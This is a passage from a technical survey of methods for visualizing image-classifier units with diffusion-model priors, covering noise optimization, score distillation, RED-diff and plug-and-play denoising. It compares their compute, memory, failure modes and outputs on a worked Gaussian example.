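Each update takes more computation as the number of sampling steps grows, so Augustin and colleagues suggest using a distilled model, which has learned to generate an image in one to eight steps. With a one-step model, an update needs only one forward and one backward pass through the generator, so there is no chain of steps to store and little need for checkpointing.

DMPlug, a method by Wang and colleagues, shortens the sampling chain without a distilled model. It runs an ordinary diffusion model for only three DDIM steps and optimizes the starting noise to restore a damaged image. Three steps are too few to generate good photographs from random noise, but they were enough for restoration.

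On face images with a nonlinear blur, DMPlug reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.6 decibels (higher is better). The best competitor reached 28.5, and DPS, the one-step method behind EnergyDPS, reached 24.6. Optimizing the finished image therefore had a large advantage on this nonlinear objective, and an activation is also a nonlinear objective.

However, the result may not carry over to visualizing units. A blurred photograph determines most of the picture, so the optimizer can use it to correct the defects of a three-step sampler. A unit's activation is a single number that constrains the image very little, so the defects would probably remain. A distilled model avoids this problem because its images look natural from the start.

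Optimization can also take a lot of compute even when the sampler uses few steps. In an experiment on enlarging small images, Wang and colleagues allowed up to 6,000 updates. With three steps per update and two passes per step, that is up to 36,000 denoiser passes, about 15 times as many as in a DiG-IN run.

The learning rate strongly affected results in the same task. Adam reached 31.5 decibels at 0.01 and 31.45 at 0.001, but only 20.2 at 0.1. The best rate, 0.01, is 10 to 40 times the one DiG-IN uses for its noise, so neither paper's value is a safe default for the other's sampler.

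### How runs go wrong

**The result depends on the starting noise.** A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the data form two equally common clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. An ideal deterministic sampler sends negative noise to the left cluster and positive noise to the right one. The slope of the output with respect to the noise is about 0.48 in the middle of a cluster and about 78 at the border between the clusters.

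Gradient ascent that starts inside a cluster therefore mostly changes details within it. If the clusters are dogs facing left and dogs facing right, the gradient gives little information about the other direction until the noise is almost at the border, where a tiny step flips the dog's direction. Several starts are more useful than one long run. Drawing a batch of ordinary samples and starting from the highest-scoring ones takes little compute, since with DiG-IN's settings three samples take about as much as one update.

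**Gradients can explode or vanish.** The same two slopes differ by a factor of about 160, and no fixed step size suits both. Wallace and colleagues report that gradients grew through the repeated denoiser calls. They used a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 30 for one-step guidance, though momentum accounts for part of the gap. Clipping the gradient, as DOODL does, or using Adam prevents a single enormous step. Neither helps when the gradient is so small that rounding errors dominate it, and it is then better to restart from new noise.

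**The optimization can go on too long.** In Wang and colleagues' restorations, image quality rose to a peak and then declined as the optimizer began to fit the noise in the measurement. They stop the run when the variance among recent results reaches a minimum, a rule that needs no clean image for comparison. It came within 0.6 decibels of the peak in all the tests. For a unit, it is simpler to stop when the activation reaches the level that real photographs produce. Saving the image after every update lets the user go back to an earlier version if the image breaks down before reaching that level.

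**Adversarial detail can pass through the decoder.** No later step corrects the decoder's output, so any misleading texture in it stays in the final image. DiG-IN's separate conditioning for each step may make this worse, because the conditioning of the last steps can change fine detail when little denoising remains to correct it. Keeping the last few $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$ fixed would be a simple way to test this.

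Scoring the image with other classifiers gives a further hint. Augustin and colleagues turned a custard apple into a jackfruit using four guiding classifiers. The image guided by one vision transformer got probabilities of 0.99 from that classifier and 0.90, 0.95 and 0.72 from the other three. The image guided by EVA02, a more accurate transformer, got 0.81 from EVA02 but only 0.03, 0.22 and 0.28 from the others. A gap like EVA02's can come from adversarial detail or from a real difference in what the classifiers learned, so it is a reason to examine the image more closely rather than discard it.

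**The diffusion model may not have learned the concept.** When Augustin and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a Clumber spaniel, it didn't associate the word "Clumber" with a dog and generated a person. The optimization restored the background but never produced the dog. One neuron's images also had the malformed hands and feet typical of Stable Diffusion, which a viewer could mistake for features that strongly activate the neuron. Comparing them with unoptimized images from the same prompt would expose such defects.

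## Optimizing pixels with the diffusion denoiser as a regularizer

The fourth method goes back to gradient ascent on the image itself, without a sampler. It uses the denoiser in place of a hand-designed penalty.

### One update

The image $x$ is the variable, and one update has five steps:

1. Choose a noise level $t$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and compute $x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$.
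2. Run the denoiser on $x_t$ to get the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$.
3. Subtract the added noise from the prediction and multiply the gap by a weight $\lambda_t$.
4. Run the classifier on $x$ and compute $\nabla_x s(x)$.
5. Apply both corrections, then repeat at another noise level:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\big[\beta\,\nabla_x s(x) - \lambda_t\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon\big)\big].$$

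If $x$ resembles a photograph, the gap is mostly random and averages out over many updates. If $x$ contains a pattern that photographs never contain, the predicted noise includes that pattern and the update subtracts it. The predicted clean image gives another way to read the correction:

$$x - \hat{x}_0 = \frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon\big).$$

The denoiser's part of the update therefore moves the image towards the clean image predicted from its own noisy version.

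The added noise is essential when the method has to generate new content. *A Variational Perspective on Solving Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Mardani, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested the loop on photographs with missing regions. Without the noise, or with a single noise level throughout, the image stayed close to its masked starting point.

The classifier never has to score a blurred one-step prediction, but its gradient goes straight into the pixels, without the filtering that the backward pass through the denoiser provides in guided sampling. Here the denoiser can remove meaningless patterns only after they have entered the image, and it never removes them completely. With $\lambda_t = \lambda\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, the average update is zero when

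$$x = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x}_0] + \frac{\beta}{\lambda}\,\nabla_x s(x).$$

A fully converged image thus equals the average predicted clean image plus a multiple of the raw classifier gradient, including any noise in that gradient.

### Differentiating the denoising loss

Graikos, Jojic and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion models as plug-and-play priors*, derive their version from the tilted distribution. They look for the distribution $q$ with the smallest KL divergence from it, but allow $q$ to contain only a single image. That would require the probability of the image under the diffusion model, which nobody can compute exactly. They use the bound that diffusion models optimize in training instead, which is a sum of denoising errors:

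$$L(x) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon \big\rVert^2 - \beta\,s(x).$$

Here the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes. The gradient of one denoising term is

$$2\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;J_\epsilon^\top\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon\big), \qquad J_\epsilon = \frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t},$$

so every update needs a backward pass through the denoiser.

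In *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) tried the same loss and could not get realistic images, even when they optimized pixels directly. Graikos and colleagues had made it work with carefully chosen noise levels, but Poole, Jain and colleagues found it brittle and hard to tune. They attribute this to $J_\epsilon$, which approximates a second derivative of the log density and is badly conditioned at low noise. Training the denoiser to produce accurate outputs does not guarantee that its derivative is accurate.

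### Score distillation leaves out the derivative

DreamFusion creates 3D scenes from text. It renders a scene from a random viewpoint, adds noise to the rendering and uses the denoiser's error to change the scene. Poole and colleagues drop $J_\epsilon$ and use the error itself as the update direction, as in step 5 above. They call this score distillation sampling.

Dropping a factor from a gradient usually gives a wrong gradient. In this case, it gives the right gradient of another loss. Let $q_t$ be the distribution of noisy versions of $x$, a Gaussian centred on $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x$, and let $p_t$ be the distribution of ordinary images with the same amount of noise. Their divergence is

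$$\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) = \mathbb{E}[\log q_t(x_t)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p_t(x_t)].$$

The first expectation depends only on the width of the Gaussian, so it doesn't change when $x$ moves. The second has a gradient that the denoiser already approximates, because $\nabla \log p_t(x_t) \approx -\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. Hence

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big] = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon\big].$$

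Subtracting $\epsilon$ leaves the expected direction unchanged because $\epsilon$ averages to zero, and it cancels much of the randomness because the predicted noise closely follows the added noise. Poole and colleagues report that this speeds up optimization and can improve the result.

Mardani and colleagues connect the two losses. The KL divergence falls as the noise grows, at a rate proportional to the squared denoising error. If the denoiser is exact, a weighted sum of squared errors over all noise levels can therefore be rewritten as a weighted sum of KL divergences, whose gradient can be computed without $J_\epsilon$. The only condition on the error's weight is that it must be zero when there is no noise.

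The two losses still differ in how they weight the noise levels. Equal weights on the squared errors, as in the formula for $L(x)$, correspond to negative weights on the KL divergence wherever $\alpha_t$ is below about 0.28 on the common linear schedule. At those levels, a larger divergence from ordinary images lowers the combined loss. This may be one reason Graikos and colleagues had trouble optimizing all noise levels at once.

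Without the derivative, the program computes an update direction but not the value of the KL divergence, so there is no loss curve to show whether a run has converged or which of two runs did better. The updates might also never converge, because a trained denoiser is not necessarily the exact gradient of any function.

### Why neither version draws samples

Both derivations restrict $q$ to one image, and the best single image is a mode of the target distribution, which may not look like a typical sample. The KL divergence also does not penalize $q$ for missing the other kinds of image that activate the unit.

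The random noise in each update doesn't change this. It is used to estimate an average over noisy versions of the image, and smaller steps average more of it away. A Langevin sampler instead adds noise to the image itself, in an amount that keeps it moving among all plausible results. Poole and colleagues call their method a sampler but acknowledge that it is mode-seeking.

### RED-diff and the order of the noise levels

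RED-diff, the method of Mardani and colleagues, restores damaged images. It approximates the distribution of possible originals with a Gaussian and shrinks its width to zero. This gives the loop above, with the error in matching the damaged image replacing $-\beta s(x)$. The denoiser term has weight $\lambda_t = \lambda\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, so the correction is $\lambda(x - \hat{x}_0)$ and a single number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior.

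The published settings differ a good deal:

| Use | Variable | Starting point | Noise levels | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising loss, faces | Pixels | Gaussian noise | Step 1,000 down to 200 | 200 |
| RED-diff, restoration | Pixels | Damaged image | Step 1,000 down to 1 | 1,000 |
| DreamFusion, 3D scenes | Scene parameters | Random scene | Random, from 2% to 98% of the range | 15,000 |

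For images, going from high noise to low noise works best. In a comparison by Mardani and colleagues, this order gave clearly better examples than a random or rising one. Using 25 noise levels in each update smeared fine texture. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) also runs RED-diff from high noise to low. For handwritten digits, Graikos and colleagues let the noise level oscillate as it fell, so that later updates could still revise the overall shape.

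A small example suggests why the order of noise levels matters. Suppose the prior contains just two photographs, identical except for the fur texture in a 32 by 32 pixel patch, where they differ by about 0.1 per colour value on a scale from −1 to 1. At high noise, when $\alpha_t$ is below about 0.22, the image with the smallest KL divergence is the average of the two, with a blurred patch. At lower noise, the average is no longer the best image, and the optimization moves to one of the two textures. Going from high to low noise finishes at these low levels, while a random order keeps returning to levels where the blurred average is best.

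The weights affect how much the classifier can influence the image at each noise level. Mardani and colleagues found that with equal weights, the correction grew out of control at one end of the schedule. Their weight $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ reproduced the original images most accurately, and its square root gave the most realistic images. DreamFusion worked about as well with equal weights as with weights of $1-\alpha_t$. Adam, the optimizer in RED-diff, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it partly cancels a change in the overall weight but doesn't cancel a change in the balance between denoiser and classifier.

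The learning rate sets a similar trade-off. In RED-diff, a rate of 0.05 gave more accurate restorations and 0.5 gave more realistic ones. With plain gradient steps and $\eta\lambda = 1$, each update would replace the image with the current $\hat{x}_0$, and part of the random noise would carry over into the next update. Smaller steps average out that noise and settle closer to a peak, which would explain the difference between the two rates.

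One hundred updates were enough for realistic inpainting. The kernel Inception distance (lower is better) was 22.05 after 10 updates, 1.93 after 100 and 2.17 after 1,000. A photograph with a hole already determines much of the picture, so visualizing a unit may well take more updates.

RED-diff's lead over guided sampling is harder to judge. On inpainting, RED-diff reached a distance of 0.86 at 0.05 seconds per step, while DPS reached 15.28 at 0.23 seconds per step. On a nonlinear blur, Mardani and colleagues report 45.0 decibels for RED-diff and 6.4 for DPS. But an all-grey image would typically score above 6.4, and DPS reached 24.6 decibels in DMPlug's test on blurred faces. DPS was probably not working properly in this comparison, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a unit.

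### Alternating denoising with gradient steps

Plug-and-play methods keep the same two influences but apply them in turn. Park, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Priors as a Score-Based Method*, show how to put a pretrained diffusion denoiser into several of these methods without retraining. One of them, DPIR, works through a falling series of noise levels $\sigma_k$. With an activation as the objective, its two steps become

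$$x_k = \arg\max_x\;\Big[\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\lambda}\,s(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - z_{k-1}\rVert^2\Big], \qquad z_k = x_k - \sigma_k\,\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_k,\,t\big).$$

The first step raises the score while keeping the image close to the last denoised one, and a few gradient steps can approximate this update. The second step scales the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and denoises it at the step number $t$ that satisfies $\sigma_k = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. As $\sigma_k$ falls, the classifier can change the image less. The run also ends with a denoising step, which removes some of the classifier noise that the simultaneous update leaves in the image.

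Park and colleagues compared priors on 100 motion-blurred ImageNet photographs. Replacing the older denoiser in DPIR with a diffusion model raised accuracy only slightly, from 30.52 to 30.65 decibels, but lowered the perceptual distance to the originals from 0.251 to 0.206.

DPIR adds no noise before denoising, but Mardani and colleagues found that their loop got stuck without added noise. The difference probably comes from the task, since a blurred photograph still shows the whole scene, while a missing region gives the denoiser nothing to sharpen. Visualizing a unit from scratch is more like filling in a missing region, so adding fresh noise before each denoising step is safer.

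Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Probabilistic Imaging using Diffusion Models as Plug-and-Play Priors*, make both steps random and thereby turn the alternation into a true sampler. For an activation, the first step draws $z$ from a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(\beta\,s(z) - \frac{\lVert z - x\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\Big)$$

with a short Langevin run. The second step treats $z$ as a photograph with noise of standard deviation $\rho$ and runs ordinary reverse sampling from that level to a clean image. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the distribution of the images approaches the tilted distribution, provided both steps are exact. Wu and colleagues start with a large $\rho$ and lower it gradually, which helps the chain avoid poor local solutions.

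The method was designed for measurements with formulas that work on any input, such as those used to image black holes. While $\rho$ is large, however, $z$ is a noisy image, and the gradient of a classifier not trained on noisy images may be meaningless there. Starting from a good image with a small $\rho$ would reduce this problem, but the sampler would explore less.

### The closest test with a classifier

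The best evidence for using a denoiser this way with an ordinary classifier comes from an experiment on faces. Graikos and colleagues combined an unconditional face model with a separately trained ResNet-18 that recognizes attributes such as blond hair, smiling or eyeglasses. They raised the classifier's log-probabilities for chosen attributes. These are class outputs, but the aim was to generate faces with those attributes, not to learn what the classifier responds to.

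They could not find a fixed weight that balanced the two gradients, so they limited the classifier's gradient to at most half the length of the denoising gradient. This prevents the classifier from overwhelming the denoiser, whatever the units of the score. The drawback for visualization is that a chosen $\beta$ no longer determines the activation. To reach a target activation, one would have to vary the limit and measure the result.

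The images showed the requested attributes but also visible noise, as expected from the formula for a converged image. Graikos and colleagues cleaned them by adding noise up to step 200 and then denoising with the diffusion model alone. On the common schedule, this replaces about a third of the image's variance with noise. Sometimes that was too little to repair a face, but adding more noise risked erasing the attribute. Because the clean-up doesn't use the classifier, the activation needs to be measured again afterwards.

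Some failures remained. For "eyeglasses", the classifier's gradient drew the outline of a frame on the face, but the diffusion model never completed it. For "wavy hair", the gradient added curved lines that were enough to fool the classifier. Graikos and colleagues suggest that a more robust classifier would help. But the curved lines are useful for explaining this classifier, because they show how little it needs to detect wavy hair.

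For handwritten digits, Graikos and colleagues steadily lowered the classifier's weight to zero during the run. The same schedule would reduce leftover noise in a unit's image, but the unit's activation may also drop in the last updates.

None of these works applies score distillation, RED-diff or alternating denoising to a hidden neuron or channel of an image classifier. Poole and colleagues used no external classifier, and the evidence for RED-diff and the plug-and-play methods comes from image reconstruction.

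### What direct ascent on a latent needs

With a latent diffusion model, one can optimize the compressed image $z$ instead of the pixels. The denoiser's correction then applies directly to $z$, and only the classifier's gradient has to pass back through the decoder. Optimizing the pixels requires encoding them at every update and passing the denoiser's correction back through the encoder. *Text-driven Visual Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Prior* (2023) points out that score distillation on latents does not use what the decoder has learned about turning a latent into a detailed image, which can make the results worse.

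Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, optimized latents to visualize features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared single channels of one layer with features from a sparse autoencoder. Because the target was inside the diffusion model, they could skip the decoder during optimization, which made each run roughly ten times faster. This speedup isn't available when the target is in an image classifier.

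Their method, latent visualization by optimization, uses no score distillation. It therefore shows what gradient ascent on a latent needs when no denoiser corrects it. They tuned the following aids on 30 channels and 30 sparse features, judging the images by eye:

| Aid | Effect |
|---|---|
| Starting from a generated image | Essential. Without it, every tested channel and feature ended in high-frequency noise. |
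| Weakening high frequencies in the gradient | Better or equal in nearly every comparison |
| Small random shifts, rotations and rescaling | Helped both kinds of target |
| Penalty on latent values beyond ±3 | Helped both kinds of target |
| Penalty on a mean far from 0 or a standard deviation far from 1 | Used only for sparse features |
| Total variation penalty and blurred gradients | Helped single channels, but blurring harmed sparse features |
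| Adding noise to match the denoiser's step | No consistent benefit |

They made the starting image by artificially strengthening the same feature while the diffusion model generated a picture, so the image could already have contained the content later attributed to the optimization. But for two sparse features described in detail, the starting images were mostly plain grey strokes or surfaces, while the optimized ones showed diagonal compositions and human figures, so the optimization must have supplied most of that content.

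This method can't strengthen a classifier's unit inside a diffusion model. The nearest substitute would be an ordinary diffusion sample that already activates the unit. The two penalties on latent values are easier to reuse, because they keep $z$ in the range the decoder was trained on. The decoder produces oversaturated and overexposed images when $z$ is outside that range.

Even with these aids, single channels often gave unclear results. The latents optimized for one channel raised its activation to 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use, but the images mixed eyes, paws and fur without forming an animal. A strong activation therefore doesn't show that the regularization worked. Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the unclear results to channels that represent several concepts at once.

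### Smooth textures, strong colours and little variety

Poole and colleagues report that score distillation often produces smoother and more saturated images than ordinary sampling. Restoration experiments show a similar loss of detail. RED-diff was the most accurate of four methods at enlarging small images (25.95 decibels), but its images were also perceptually the furthest from the originals (a distance of 0.25, against 0.16 for DPS). In Park and colleagues' deblurring test, the plug-and-play methods were more accurate than a sampler using the same diffusion model, but the sampler's images were perceptually slightly closer to the originals.

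DreamFusion reduces the smoothing by strengthening the influence of its text prompt, with a classifier-free guidance weight of 100. Image samplers typically use 5 to 30. Smaller weights gave oversmoothed scenes. A unit has no prompt, and raising $\beta$ instead is likely to bring back the saturated colours and repeated textures of strong guidance. Finishing at low noise levels recovers texture with fewer of these side effects.

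Limiting the range of colour values can partly remedy saturation. DreamFusion passes its colours through a sigmoid function, which keeps them between 0 and 1, and Poole and colleagues suspect that this is why it tolerates such strong guidance. For pixel optimization, one can write $x$ as a rescaled sigmoid of an unrestricted variable and optimize that variable. The colours can still cluster near the two limits, so a histogram of pixel values is worth checking.

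The lack of variety is harder to fix. DreamFusion's scenes changed little between random seeds. Poole and colleagues blame the KL divergence, and also note that heavy noise may leave the distribution with few separate peaks. Mardani and colleagues list low diversity as a limitation in their conclusion, but in their appendix they describe the inpainting results from different seeds as sufficiently diverse. They suggest a higher learning rate or fewer updates to increase diversity. When visualizing a unit, one could also start from several different photographs or samples, though similar results from each start wouldn't prove that the unit responds to only one thing.

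Variational score distillation, introduced for 3D generation in *ProlificDreamer*, addresses the cause by fitting a distribution of images instead of one. The noisy versions of several images no longer form a single Gaussian, so the added noise $\epsilon$ is no longer the right thing to subtract. A second denoiser $\epsilon_\phi$, trained during the run on the current images, takes its place:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \epsilon_\phi(x_t,t).$$

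If all the images became identical, a perfectly trained second denoiser would return exactly the added noise, and the method would reduce to ordinary score distillation. Mardani and colleagues mention this method as an example of the richer distribution that natural images require, since widening their own Gaussian would only add noise to one picture. However, training another network for each unit would take a lot of compute and remove much of the appeal of a method that otherwise needs only forward passes through a fixed denoiser.

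## Comparing cost, stability and artifacts, and choosing a method

Depending on the method, one image takes a few hundred network passes or several thousand. The counts follow directly from the algorithms.

### Network passes and memory

Let $T$ be the number of sampling steps, $k$ the number of times each step runs, $m$ the number of backward-guidance steps, $N$ the number of optimization updates and $c$ the number of crops the classifier scores per update. Let $D$ be the memory for the activations needed to backpropagate through one denoiser evaluation, and $C$ the same for the classifier, plus the decoder if the diffusion model works on latents. Every method also needs memory for the networks' weights.

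| Method | Denoiser passes | Classifier passes | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the predicted clean image | $2T$ | $2T$ | $D + C$ |
| Universal guidance | $2Tk$ | $2Tk(1+m)$ | $D + C$ |
| Latent optimization with checkpointing | $3TN$ | $2Nc$ | $\max(D, C)$ and $T$ small latents |
| Pixel optimization with score distillation | $N$ | $2N$ | $C$ |

The second row matches *Conditional Image Generation with Pretrained Generative Model* (2023), which counts $Tk$ steps for forward guidance and $Tkm$ gradient steps for backward guidance. Classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser twice per step, so it doubles the denoiser passes in any row. The denoising loss of Graikos and colleagues needs $2N$ denoiser passes instead of $N$ because it backpropagates through the denoiser.

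Without checkpointing, latent optimization would need about $TD + C$ of memory. *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) describes this linear growth with $T$ and avoids it by recomputing the denoiser's activations. The program can free the classifier's activations before it recomputes the first denoiser evaluation, so peak memory can be lower than in guided sampling.

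Published figures support this. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) reports that its optimization runs used about 15 to 20 GB of memory on a single graphics card, far less than the near-terabyte that Wallace and colleagues estimated for storing everything. *DITTO* (2024), which optimizes the starting noise of a music generator, reports that the invertible sampler in DOODL takes twice the time and memory of checkpointing. The doubled time matches the pass counts, which are six per step for DOODL and three for checkpointing.

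Truncated backpropagation, another way to save memory, cannot be used to optimize the starting noise. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) backpropagates through only the last few sampling steps. This works for training the diffusion model's weights because all steps share them, but the starting noise enters at the first step, so a truncated gradient never reaches it.

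Guided sampling can also save memory at the expense of time by running the denoiser forward twice at each step. The program first computes $\hat{x}_0$ without storing activations, backpropagates from the score to $\hat{x}_0$, and frees the classifier's memory. It then runs the denoiser again, storing activations, and backpropagates the gradient from $\hat{x}_0$ to $x_t$. This gives the same gradient with a peak memory of $\max(D, C)$, but takes $3T$ denoiser passes instead of $2T$.

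### One budget with published settings

The next table puts numbers into the formulas. Guided sampling uses 100 steps, as in Pierzchlewicz and colleagues. Universal guidance also uses 100 steps, with four repeats and four backward steps, because Ye and colleagues found little benefit beyond those values. Latent optimization uses the settings Augustin and colleagues chose for comparing classifiers (25 steps, 15 updates, 16 crops and classifier-free guidance). Pixel optimization uses 1,000 updates, as in RED-diff.

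| Method | Denoiser passes | Classifier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the predicted clean image | 200 | 200 |
| Universal guidance | 800 | 4,000 |
| Latent optimization | 2,250 | 480 |
| Pixel optimization with score distillation | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Guided sampling uses by far the least compute. One latent optimization uses as many denoiser passes as 11 guided samples. The order of the other three methods depends on the classifier. If a classifier pass takes more than about 0.4 times the compute of a denoiser pass, universal guidance uses more compute than latent optimization. Without backward steps, it uses more only when that ratio is above about 4.5. Bansal and colleagues say a backward step uses less compute than forward guidance, which is true of a single step, but they also warn that backward guidance becomes slow when the guiding network is very large.

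Averaging the score over several copies of the image also adds classifier passes. Shen and colleagues ran a method called LGD with ten noisy copies of the predicted clean image at every step. Over 100 steps, that would take 2,000 classifier passes instead of 200, with no extra denoiser passes. With a latent diffusion model, guided sampling also has to run the decoder at every step, whereas latent optimization runs it once per update.

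### Measured run times

Zhou and colleagues measured time and peak memory on a single H100, a data-centre graphics card with 80 GB.

| Method | Seconds per image | Peak memory (MiB) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 48 | 7,765 |
| EnergyDPS | 96 | 14,567 |
| DiffExplainer | 217 | 26,471 |
| Search through ImageNet | 4,252 | 3,865 |

DiffExplainer is the closest stand-in for latent optimization because it also backpropagates through the sampler, though it optimizes a prompt instead of a latent. It uses Stable Diffusion, while EnergyDPS uses a 256-pixel ImageNet model, so part of the gap between them comes from the choice of diffusion model.

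One scan of the dataset can record the top images for all features at once. Zhou and colleagues say the dataset search takes a prohibitive amount of compute, but their figure counts a separate full scan for each feature. At four images per feature, EnergyDPS takes longer than a single scan when there are twelve or more features.

They found that EnergyDPS improves on MACO in image quality and in how clearly raters saw a shared concept. They also credit it with a marked improvement in faithfulness, but they define faithfulness as strong activation and had matched the two methods on activation.

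MACO ran for 1,000 steps. If EnergyDPS also used 1,000, the usual number for DPS, then a pass through DINOv3 took at most about as much compute as a pass through the denoiser. It took less if MACO scored several views of the image per step.

Other papers used different hardware, so only the ratios are worth comparing.

| Faster method | Slower method | Seconds per image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
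| Direct gradient on $\hat{x}_0$ (He and colleagues) | FreeDoM | 5.82 and 10.65 | 1.8 |
| Guided diffusion (Pierzchlewicz and colleagues) | Gradient ascent on pixels | 46 and 219 | 4.8 |
| FreeDoM (Yu and colleagues) | Universal guidance | 84 and about 2,400 | 29 |

Guided diffusion beat gradient ascent in the second row but took twice as long as MACO in the H100 test, probably because it used many more sampling steps in that test.

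The measurements also show that forward and backward passes take different amounts of time. In the test by He and colleagues, an unguided image took 3.41 seconds, and the denoiser's backward passes added about 4.8 seconds. If FreeDoM ran without repeats in that test, a backward pass took about 1.4 times as long as a forward one. Based on the times Mardani and colleagues give for RED-diff and DPS, the factor appears closer to 3.6. Methods that skip the denoiser's derivative therefore save more time than one would expect from counting passes.

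### The cost of finding the right settings

All these figures assume the user already knows the settings. In guided sampling, the user learns the finished image's activation only at the end, so each trial strength needs new images. Six trial strengths with four images each take 4,800 denoiser passes, more than two runs of latent optimization take. Latent and pixel optimization raise the activation gradually and can stop at the target. Guided sampling keeps its full compute advantage only if one strength suits many units. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length and capping the score both help make one strength suitable for more units.

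The guidance strength that looks best also depends on how realism is measured. In Lee and Lee's bird test, moderate guidance of the noise-predicting model improved the FID to real birds from 42.8 to 38.1 but worsened the FID to ImageNet as a whole from 5.5 to 6.7. Anyone tuning the strength on the ImageNet FID would have switched guidance off. When visualizing a unit, it is better to compare the generated images with real photographs that strongly activate the unit than with photographs in general.

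Lee and Lee repeated the test with LGD and FreeDoM at about 100 network evaluations per image. The model that predicts clean images performed best with both, as it had with DPS. Switching between these guidance methods is therefore unlikely to make up for a diffusion model that responds badly to guidance.

### An example that can be solved by hand

The methods also differ in their final outputs, and this difference can be calculated exactly for a Gaussian prior. The following calculation is original to this comparison.

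Let an "image" have 10,000 values, and let the prior be a standard Gaussian, so each value is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the projection $s(x) = w \cdot x$ on a fixed vector $w$ of length 1, and $\beta = 5$. Ordinary samples have an activation of about 0, give or take 1, and a length of about 100. Completing the square gives the tilted distribution:

$$p(x)\,e^{5\,w\cdot x} \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 \lVert x - 5w\rVert^2\big).$$

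Tilted samples are thus ordinary samples shifted by $5w$. Their activation is about 5 and their length is still about 100.

Pixel optimization with a correctly scaled prior penalty maximizes $5\,w\cdot x - \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$. It stops at $x = 5w$, which has the right activation but a length of only 5. The prior density there is $e^{5000}$ times as high as at a typical tilted sample, but no sample looks like it because its components in the other 9,999 directions are all zero. Score distillation stops at the same point if its average correction equals $-x$. With RED-diff's weights, the average correction is $-\lambda(1-\alpha_t)\,x$, so it stops at $5w/(\lambda(1-\alpha_t))$ instead. This point moves outwards as the noise falls, so the classifier weight must shrink during a run that ends at low noise.

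In latent optimization, an ideal DDIM sampler with very small steps returns the starting noise unchanged under this prior, so optimizing the noise on the sphere of radius 100 ends at $100w$. This result has the right length, but its activation is 100 and it has no component in any direction other than $w$. If the run stops at an activation of 5, the components in the other directions have shrunk by only about 0.1%, and the result is practically a tilted sample. The stopping point therefore matters far more here than the length constraint.

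Guidance on the predicted clean image is exact in this example. Given $x_t$, the possible clean images follow a Gaussian with mean $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_t$ and variance $1-\alpha_t$ in every direction, so

$$\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta\,w\cdot x_0} \,\big|\, x_t\big] = \beta\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;w\cdot x_t + \tfrac12\beta^2(1-\alpha_t).$$

The last term does not depend on $x_t$, so its gradient is zero. The remaining gradient is $\beta\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,w$, which is also the gradient of $\beta s(\hat{x}_0)$. With the step size $\zeta_t = (1-a_t)/\sqrt{a_t}$ and small steps, the sampler draws from the tilted distribution. A constant step size $\zeta$ gives an activation of about $275\,\zeta\beta$ on the common thousand-step schedule, and adjusting $\beta$ to the measured activation fully corrects this.

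In universal guidance with correctly scaled forward guidance, repeating steps does not change the result. Each backward step pushes further along $w$, so the activation rises above 5.

| Method | Activation | Length | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution (the target) | about 5 | about 100 | Yes |
| Guidance on the predicted clean image | about 5 | about 100 | Yes |
| Universal guidance without backward steps | about 5 | about 100 | Yes |
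| Latent optimization, run to the end | 100 | 100 | No |
| Latent optimization, stopped at 5 | 5 | 100 | Yes |
| Pixel optimization with the exact prior | 5 | 5 | No |

A nonlinear score breaks the agreement between guided sampling and the target. Take $s(x) = \tfrac12 (w\cdot x)^2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, for which the tilted distribution has a variance of 5 along $w$. The exact correction is now $1/(1-\beta(1-\alpha_t))$ times as strong as the one from the predicted clean image. This factor is about 5 at the start of sampling and falls to 1 at the end. Over a whole run with small steps, guided sampling reaches a variance of

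$$\frac{e^{2\beta}-1}{2\beta} \approx 2.5,$$

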